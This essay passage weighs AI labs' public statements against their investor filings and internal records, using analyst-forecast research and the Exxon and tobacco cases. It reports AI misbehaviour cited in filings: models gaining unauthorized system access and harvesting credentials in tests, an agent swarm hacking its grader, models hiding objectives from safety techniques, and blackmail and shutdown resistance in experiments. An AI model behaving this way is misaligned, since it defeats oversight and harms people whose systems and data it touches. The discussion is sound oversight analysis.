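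Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared the two kinds of advice to separate these explanations. A sincere optimist expects high earnings and should be optimistic in both. A strategic analyst should recommend the shares strongly but forecast earnings modestly, because recommendations and forecasts influence different investors. In New York Stock Exchange trading records, small investors took recommendations at face value, even from analysts with a conflict of interest, while large investors discounted them. Only large investors responded to whether a new earnings forecast was good or bad news. An inflated recommendation therefore attracts small buyers and does the analyst little harm, whereas an inflated forecast gains little and hurts the analyst's reputation with large investors. Company managers also encourage this pattern, since they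 like favorable recommendations but prefer forecasts low enough to beat.

The data covered US-listed companies from the mid-1990s to 2008. Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured optimism as the difference between an analyst's figure and the consensus. They called an analyst *affiliated* with a company if the analyst's bank had helped the company go public in the past five years or sell more shares in the past two. Affiliated analysts gave a "buy" or "strong buy" 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were no higher. They also kept "strong buy" ratings 40 days longer, although they updated their forecasts at almost the same speed as other analysts.

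In the strictest comparison, the same analyst issued the rating and the forecast for the same stock on the same day. The researchers included only analysts who were affiliated with some of their companies and not with others, so differences in personality could not easily explain the results. A more favorable rating went with a lower forecast when the analyst was affiliated with the company, and with a slightly higher forecast when the analyst was not, though the second result could have been chance. For affiliated analysts, a rating one standard deviation more favorable went with a forecast 59 percent more pessimistic.

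An analyst might honestly expect a bad year followed by many good ones, which would justify a strong rating and a low forecast for the first year. Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested this explanation using forecasts of long-term growth and found that affiliated analysts were less optimistic in those forecasts too.

They then gave each pair of statements a score:

score = (rating − consensus rating) − 100 × (forecast − consensus forecast) / share price

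They counted any score above zero as strategic, and 56 percent of the pairs scored above zero. An analyst who scored above zero on a stock had a 62 percent chance of doing so the next time, compared with 49 percent for an analyst who had not. Affiliation made almost no difference to these rates, so the score seems to pick up habits that a list of conflicts of interest would miss.

The 56 percent figure depends on how the researchers scaled ratings and forecasts, so it is less reliable than their finding that affiliation reverses the relationship between the two, which doesn't depend on the scaling. Suppose the consensus rating is 3.7, the consensus forecast is $2.00 and the share price is $50. An analyst who says "strong buy," which counts as 5, and forecasts $2.20 seems consistently optimistic. But the rating is 1.3 points above consensus and the forecast is above consensus by only 0.4 percent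 of the share price. The score is therefore 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, which counts as strategic, and the analyst would have to forecast $2.65 to avoid that label.

### What the test can detect

The formula from the previous section, s = m + b + e, shows why the method is attractive. If a speaker addresses two audiences about the same thing, the belief m is the same in both statements and cancels out:

s₁ − s₂ = (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

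Apart from noise, the gap between what a speaker tells two audiences reflects only the difference between the two biases. An observer can measure it without knowing what the speaker believes, or even what is true.

The method's main weakness is that it can't detect a bias that is the same for both audiences. If Anthropic wanted both to alarm regulators and to impress customers, as its critics say, it could exaggerate equally to both and still pass the test. Speakers who had persuaded themselves of a mistaken view would also pass, because they would sincerely tell both audiences the same thing. When the statements do differ, the gap doesn't show which one is closer to what the speaker believes. The affiliated analysts, for example, may have slanted their low forecasts too, to give managers a target they could beat.

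For AI labs, the hardest condition to meet is that both statements answer the same question. Analysts' ratings and earnings forecasts don't answer exactly the same question either, but a company's expected earnings bear directly on whether its shares are worth buying. Malmendier and Shanthikumar also had thousands of pairs of ratings and forecasts, and a consensus to compare them with.

### Anthropic's essay and its prospectus

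The closest parallel at an AI lab comes from autumn 2026, when Anthropic addressed the public and then, six weeks later, investors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*, which he said companies must pursue "very carefully, if at all." The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire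 internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first.

The four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right," as Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'*. Neither statement was binding. Both men also had a competitive reason to agree. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A slowdown could preserve its lead or give its rivals time to catch up,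 so Anthropic and its rivals could each support one for selfish reasons while expecting different results.

AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) suggests that the companies may have been pursuing political goals before the November midterm elections, as well as money. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was expected to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The warning and the sales pitch are consistent, because someone who believes that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful would expect it to be both very dangerous and very lucrative. The inconsistency to look for in labs accused of playing down danger is telling legislators that their models are ordinary software while telling investors that the models will soon replace most office workers.

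On October 26, Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document US companies must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," particularly if people misused it or gave it a lot of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company acknowledged this concern even "within our organization." Anthropic also warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention," and that the damage might be more than any insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover.

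Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28 percent, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). In the prospectus of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, they fill 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15 percent.

### Extraordinary or played down?

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the filing's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. The section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, but Meta went public in 2012, long before it faced questions about rogue AI. The second-longest risk section in Mills' comparison, at 50,400 words, belonged to the quantum computer maker Quantinuum. Evidently, a company can write at great length about risk without expecting its products to endanger humanity.

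Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, had the opposite reaction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that existential risk came up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot."

Both descriptions can be accurate, because the two writers used different baselines. Mills compared Anthropic with other companies going public, few of which have mentioned human extinction. Mowshowitz compared the filing with what Anthropic and its employees say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. Mowshowitz's kind of comparison is the one needed for the two-tongues test, which is whether one speaker changes the message for different listeners.

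Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic told investors in the filing that it would not slow down alone. Amodei had told the public the same thing in the September essay, where the embedded evaluators were the only step he committed the company to taking unilaterally. Readers who remembered only "we must slow the pace" may have thought he had promised more, which would make the two documents seem to conflict.

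Amodei's essays and Anthropic's filing differ more on recursive self-improvement. Amodei had questioned whether companies should pursue it at all. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that it is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A person could consistently believe both that a technology is dangerous and that any company that gives it up alone will fail. Such a person would ask for rules that bind every competitor, as Amodei did after the filing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A strategic speaker might make the same proposal if the limits would hurt its rivals more. Even so, Amodei was publicly asking the government to restrict something his company had just described to investors as essential,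 which makes it harder to argue that the essays were only for show.

Anthropic also describes what it gives up for safety differently to the public and to investors. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thought that the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus. One would expect this from a company that slants its message, because the public admires such sacrifices but they reduce shareholders' returns. But Anthropic does tell investors, on the first pages of the filing, that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

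Amodei expressed optimism in his public writing as well as to investors. His September essay opens with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds it frustrating that Amodei always starts this way.

The audiences also overlapped. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that both companies had already filed for share offerings in June. Amodei would have known when he wrote his essay in September that future shareholders would read it, and Anthropic's lawyers would have known in October that legislators and journalists would read the prospectus. A speaker whose audiences overlap has less freedom to tell each group what it wants to hear, as the theory of two audiences predicts. The similarity of the two documents is therefore weaker evidence of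 sincerity than it would be if each audience had seen only its own document.

### Why a prospectus is poor testimony

Companies have a legal reason to be accurate in a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact needed to keep readers from being misled. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that companies going public have to set out the risks "very clearly."

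The law discourages false reassurance much more than excessive warnings. A company that warns too little may have to compensate investors for their losses. Excessive warnings may put off a few buyers, but hardly anyone sues when a disaster they were warned about doesn't happen. Lawyers therefore list every danger they can think of, usually with the word "could" and no probability. Leaders who think the chance of catastrophe is one in four can approve the same wording as leaders who think it is one in a million.

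Anthropic also had little choice about including this warning. Its chief executive had just published an essay saying that AI agents might soon take over the internet. If the company had then sold shares without mentioning the danger, and an AI accident had made them worthless, shareholders would have used the essay as evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose that worried leaders would include the warning with probability 0.95, and unworried leaders in the same legal position with probability 0.85. The likelihood ratio is 1.12, so reading the warning would raise an observer's estimate that the leaders are worried from 50 to only 53 percent.

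The passive voice that bothered Mowshowitz may also have a legal explanation. Liability to shareholders encourages a company to mention the danger, but writing "we believe our product may kill people" would help anyone who later sues over an injury. That discourages the company from saying how seriously it takes the danger. A general statement that AI poses risks satisfies investors' lawyers while admitting less.

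The business sections of a prospectus, by contrast, are meant to persuade people to buy. Anthropic's founders included a letter describing AI as something that "can be used for ill as well as good" and presenting the company as a way to get the benefits while avoiding the dangers. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety. Some talk of danger therefore helps sell the company, if the danger comes mainly from AI in general and Anthropic appears to be the careful supplier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes weighing the promise and the peril as a challenge unique to this company's investors.

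### Passages that deserve more weight

Each part of a prospectus has a predictable slant, so the most useful passages are those that go against it or that a court could check. Warnings specific to Anthropic are more informative than warnings about AI in general. According to Nolan, the company disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result." It added that the models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, so if they misbehave inside the company, they could undermine the work meant to detect it. A company that markets itself as the safe choice has a commercial reason not to volunteer this. But its lawyers may have insisted on the disclosure, so it is weaker evidence than the same admission would be in a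 sales brochure.

Accounts of past events are also better evidence than predictions. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing a risk as hypothetical after the problem had already occurred, so companies have good reason to report what has gone wrong. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read an individual's personal information.

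Reassurances in the risk factors also deserve weight, because shareholders could sue over them. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that these models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), written for a more technical audience, had also reported no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

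Anthropic's statements about its blackmail experiments are a similar pair. Mills reports that the company warned investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. The original study's caveats, such as the fact that the prompts were tuned, matter a great deal to someone estimating the danger, but much less to a lawyer who wants to make sure nobody can later claim the company concealed the result.

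The description of the business plan may be the most revealing passage, because investors can sue if a company misstates what it intends to do with their money. Anthropic writes there that it must use AI to build better AI or lose to its competitors, and this is probably its real plan. That is good evidence that its leaders expect very rapid progress, an expectation that also underlies the public warnings. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous they think that progress will be.

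### Counting words about risk

Journalists have also compared how often labs mention risk. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times count of words in official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. In the first half of 2026, 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman.

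A difference of that size is unlikely to be noise, and it shows that Anthropic made danger and regulation a much larger part of its public image. But such rates also depend on what else a company publishes, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic was eight times as worried. Suppose two labs each use 100 risk words in equally alarming safety reports. If the first publishes 20,000 words in total, its rate is 5 per 1,000. If the second also publishes a lot of product news, bringing its total to 160,000 words, its rate is about 0.6 per 1,000.

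The word count's categories add to the problem. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon for much of the year over its refusal to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Any company in that position would write about restrictions, whatever it thought about the dangers of AI. And in June, the month of the Financial Times count, Stan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published papers calling for a global slowdown in AI development. A reader of those papers would have thought the companies agreed much more than the word count implied.

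The count also combines all of a company's audiences, so it can't show whether the company tells them different things. It would be more useful to calculate separate rates for each company's testimony, product pages and investor documents. If one lab's rate fell sharply when it addressed customers and a rival's did not, researchers would at least have an idea of where to look for slanted messages.

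The political context of the count is more informative than the numbers. Critics blamed Anthropic's warnings for a US decision in June to bar foreigners from using its newest models. If they were right, the company had learned that its warnings could lose it customers, yet Amodei issued a stronger one in September. That is some evidence against the theory that he issues warnings only because they benefit the company, but it is limited, because a ban aimed at one company hurts it far more than the industry-wide rules he requested in September.

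### Pairs at other labs

Similar pairs are harder to find elsewhere, and the best-documented older one comes from OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. A month later, Time magazine published a 2022 paper in which OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. A sincere company could have made both statements, although together they seem to show OpenAI asking for strict rules in public and resisting them in private. Altman's proposal concerned the most powerful models and future ones, while the European paper was about the legal category of an existing and much weaker model. OpenAI did, however, clearly have a commercial interest in the answer it gave the Europeans.

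*The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an October 2026 Axios story that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were secretly planning for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that shut down banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover many scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. If the story is accurate, executives were preparing in private for the sort of event that Amodei had described in public, as we would expect if their alarm was sincere. But they were also reportedly briefing members of Congress to shape the laws that would follow such a disaster, and people who tell a reporter about private fears may want the public to hear about them.

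At xAI, the closest thing to a comparable pair of statements is Musk's three-word endorsement of the September essay and the 38 pages of risk factors in SpaceX's prospectus. The endorsement is too short to compare with anything, and the risk factors also cover rockets and satellites. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to companies that have been public for many years and earn most of their money from advertising. Their annual reports present AI as one business risk among many, so a short or bland passage would show little about what the AI researchers think. The system cards that labs publish with new models, which describe how each model behaved in safety tests, would be better for this comparison. An observer could check whether a lab described the same test result more mildly in a product announcement on the same day.

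Outsiders can currently examine Anthropic more closely than its rivals, largely because it has published more. It would be unfair to treat the inconsistencies they find at Anthropic as evidence that its rivals are more honest.

### When audiences ask different questions

A lab can give two audiences very different messages without slanting either. Investors want to know what could make their shares lose value, legislators want to know what the law should forbid, and customers want to know whether a product will work safely in their business. A lab might sincerely believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a decade and that its current model is perfectly safe for processing invoices. Its testimony would then sound frightened and its sales material relaxed, because they address different risks.

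To rule this out, researchers would have to compare how each document answers narrow questions about a given safety result, such as whether the behavior has occurred outside a test, how often it occurred, whether existing safeguards would have stopped it, and what the lab expects within a year. People who did not know the intended audience could then score each answer. A contradiction on one of these questions would be hard to explain innocently. A difference in emphasis would mean little by itself, but it would be more suspicious if it repeatedly favored the lab's interests across audiences, much as analysts' past inconsistency helped predict which of them would be inconsistent again.

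Regulators can make the comparison easier by questioning labs directly. When a company files to go public, SEC staff usually send it written comments, require answers, and later publish the correspondence. They could ask an AI lab to reconcile its prospectus with its chief executive's public forecast, for instance by explaining whether the company expects a dangerous swarm of AI agents within a year, and on what basis. The lab would then have to tell investors what it expects on the same question and over the same period as in its public statements.

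## Checking public readings against internal records

What people at a company write to one another about safety results is usually closer to what they believe than what the company publishes. An engineer who estimates a model's danger for a colleague wants the colleague to plan for the true figure, because both will have to deal with the consequences if the estimate is wrong. The internal estimate should therefore have less bias (b) in the formula s = m + b + e, which splits a statement into belief, bias and noise. If a company answers the same question internally and in public at about the same time, the difference between the answers shows roughly how far it slants the public one.

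Checking a lab's public readings against its internal records can also expose a lab that exaggerates equally to every audience, which comparing its statements to different audiences cannot. It doesn't reveal self-persuasion, because people who have talked themselves into a view will write it in their memos too.

### Oil and tobacco companies

The best example comes from climate science. In 2015, investigative journalists discovered memos showing that the oil company Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet, with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050." Most early studies of such documents analyzed their wording, but *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company scientists' temperature projections with the warming that followed and with projections by academic and government scientists.

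According to a conference summary by Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023), most of Exxon's projections proved accurate and were at least as skillful as the independent ones. The Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) quotes Supran on how the company's public statements contradicted its own data. The table compares the two.

| Subject | What the company's scientists concluded | What the company did in public |
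|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Their projections agreed with independent models | Criticized models and exaggerated the uncertainty |
| A coming ice age | They correctly rejected the idea | Promoted a myth of global cooling |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | They predicted the date accurately | Professed not to know when, or whether, anyone could measure it |
| How much carbon people could burn and keep warming below 2°C | They made a reasonable estimate | Kept silent about the risk that fossil fuel reserves would lose their value |

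In 2017, Supran and Oreskes measured the same contrast across 187 of the company's documents. Eighty percent of the internal documents and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people. Only 12 percent of the paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times* did, and 81 percent of them expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil has maintained that its critics' accusations are false, and its scientists did publish much of their work in journals. The records also can't show that every executive who approved an advertisement believed the scientists. But honest ignorance is a poor explanation, because the company had good forecasts on the questions it called unsettled. The method worked so well because the scientists had written down numbers that could be checked against actual temperatures decades later. A memo that only called warming "a serious concern"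 would have been much easier to explain away.

Tobacco companies' files contain franker admissions. In 1963 the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A 1969 memo from the same company described doubt as its "product." A 1998 settlement with US states forced the industry to release millions of pages, and in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, relied on such documents when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. But the files did not settle what every individual believed. In 1994 seven chief executives told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Justice Department investigated but charged none of them with perjury, and a lawyer's memo from 31 years earlier was weak evidence of what they believed.

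### OpenAI's records in court

Nobody has published a comparable set of internal forecasts from an AI lab. Many of the internal records now public come from a 2024 lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, against the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI in May, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

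The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) catalogs the exhibits, which include emails from as early as 2015. One of the most revealing, already public before the trial, dates from January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch. In it, research director Ilya Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He argued that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He thought "it's totally OK to not share the science," but said sharing it was the best strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup."

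This email is evidence of both sincerity and strategy. Sutskever described the danger privately, where sounding worried could not earn him public approval, although one of his readers was a donor known for fearing AI. He also had a reason for OpenAI's openness that the company did not emphasize when it talked publicly about sharing research. OpenAI released the email in 2024 because it helped the company's defense by showing that Musk had agreed to less openness.

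Testimony at the trial dealt more with Altman's honesty than with his view of AI's dangers. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that he had been deceptive at times and that she worried about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." If she was right, he adapted his internal statements to his listeners, so they are poor evidence of his beliefs too.

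TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board had reviewed it, and that this was among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire Altman in November 2023. But in March 2024, OpenAI announced that an outside law firm had found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts could be partly true, since a board may lose trust in a chief executive over how he handles safety reviews without thinking any product is dangerous.

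OpenAI also answered the broader charge that it had put profit before safety. It played recorded testimony by Murati and a former board member, Tasha McCauley, to show that its leaders had believed they needed enormous outside investment to pursue the mission (The American Bazaar, 2026). Its lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had criticized the company, to concede that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own lab, xAI. But OpenAI's witnesses had interests too. Joshua Achiam acknowledged under questioning by Musk's lawyers that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million.

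Musk's claims of alarm deserve the same scrutiny. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he presented himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety, and that OpenAI replied that he had accepted a for-profit company when he thought he could control it. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* recounts that Musk also admitted he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI publishes them. That suggests he paid little attention to his lab's safety testing, but labs usually call these documents system cards or model cards, so the name may have confused him. He could also have feared AI in general while trusting his own company to build it.

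Lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, so a few embarrassing documents show little about a company as a whole. Suppose an honest lab has 100,000 emails and one in 10,000 sounds damning out of context. An opponent who searched them all would expect to find ten. The absence of damning documents can be more informative. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun" document had appeared. But the lawyers were looking mainly for evidence about a broken charitable promise. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the judge had told them, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

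### The New Yorker's documents

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published other OpenAI records in a *New Yorker* profile of Altman. In 2023 Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents for fellow board members, with memos alleging that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and the board and deceived them about internal safety protocols. One memo alleged a consistent pattern of behavior and listed "Lying" first. According to Tech Brew, the reporters also obtained more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei kept while he led safety work at OpenAI, and they argue that Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had championed in public.

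Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." The documents are useful evidence that people close to Altman distrusted him before they had rival companies to promote. Sutskever and Amodei later founded competing labs, so they now benefit from the accusations, but they could not have written the documents to gain that benefit unless they were already planning to leave.

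The documents are still one-sided. Sutskever was making a case for dismissal, so he had no reason to include occasions when Altman was candid. Deceiving a board about a safety procedure also doesn't show that a leader thinks the danger is small. He may believe in the danger but consider the procedure useless, or he may want to avoid an argument. Researchers studying Exxon could compare the company's forecasts with its public statements. A similar test of Altman would require a private estimate of how dangerous a model was and his public statement about the same model, but the memos' allegations are mostly about other things.

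### What METR saw at Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a lab can read its records without a lawsuit or a leak. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, used this kind of access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic speed-up in AI progress as a warning sign. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, describes the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

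METR also read the private version of the report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

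METR then made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

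The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the result less impressive than METR did. He noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. The team changed their minds, which is some evidence that they followed the data instead of confirming what they already thought.

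### Strategy, caution or error

The two versions of Anthropic's August report are the closest parallel at an AI lab to Exxon's two records. Both versions answer the same question on the same date, so new evidence can't explain the difference between them. That difference is much smaller than in Exxon's case, where public statements contradicted the company's scientists' forecasts. Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", is consistent with a central estimate slightly below 2, but it left out how uncertain Anthropic was. If, for illustration, the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be 46 percent. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but readers of the public version could not tell that the question was so close.

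Anthropic had a possible strategic reason for its wording, because it was preparing to sell shares and the phrase put it on the safer side of its own threshold. However, its critics usually accuse it of exaggerating, and here it understated something alarming. A company determined to hide the speed-up would also be unlikely to have given METR the private report, or to have let its chief executive publicize the speed-up a month later, as Amodei did in September when he named the acceleration of AI research as his first reason for slowing down. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR was still able to publish the figure of 1.97.

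Caution explains the wording better, if it means a researcher's reluctance to announce a result before the evidence is clear. Caution about danger would have favored announcing the result, since an early-warning threshold is meant to raise the alarm while there is still doubt. Error is plausible too, because someone summarizing a long report can easily turn "slightly below 2, possibly above" into "not yet 2." Anthropic had made analytical mistakes before. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed its February report and agreed with its conclusion about risk, but found that the evidence, including a poorly designed staff survey, did not adequately support that conclusion.

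A single understatement of this size is therefore weak evidence of strategy. Earlier drafts could help if they showed who changed the sentence and the reason they gave. A longer record could also help, because honest rounding should sometimes make a public summary more alarming than the private analysis. If a lab's summaries were always more reassuring, honest rounding would be a less likely explanation. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. A week later it was telling them that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

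Anthropic tried its own check before publishing the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic let a Claude model search its internal Slack channels, documents and code for anything that the draft described wrongly, left out or blacked out without good reason. The model finished in 24 minutes and began its review by noting its conflict of interest. The wording that METR later criticized stayed in the report. A model can search far more records than an outside team can, but this is still largely a self-check because the lab trains the model and decides what it may read.

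### Who decides what evaluators can publish

Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but called the details commercially sensitive. METR wrote that the public now has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

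A lab might redact the same page to protect trade secrets or to hide embarrassing facts, and readers can't easily tell which. METR's right to disclose that there were redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, reduces this problem. Readers can't see the evidence, but they know that evaluators who did see it reached a more alarming conclusion than Anthropic had published in August. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full version.

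The terms of access have changed quickly. METR agreed to a lighter review, published on October 20, under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that the evaluators changed none of their conclusions. Under the new terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's risk assessments but can require narrow redactions. Six METR staff now have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

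OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR non-public information for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Studies like this could eventually show whether labs that sound calm in public are also calm in private. For now, outsiders know much more about Anthropic's internal estimates than about its rivals'.

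Evaluators have their own interests. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the assessment but no other payment, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, quoting METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges added that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something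 dangerous. They matter less for whether METR can notice that a public sentence differs from a private one, and METR did notice such a difference.

### Internal documents have audiences too

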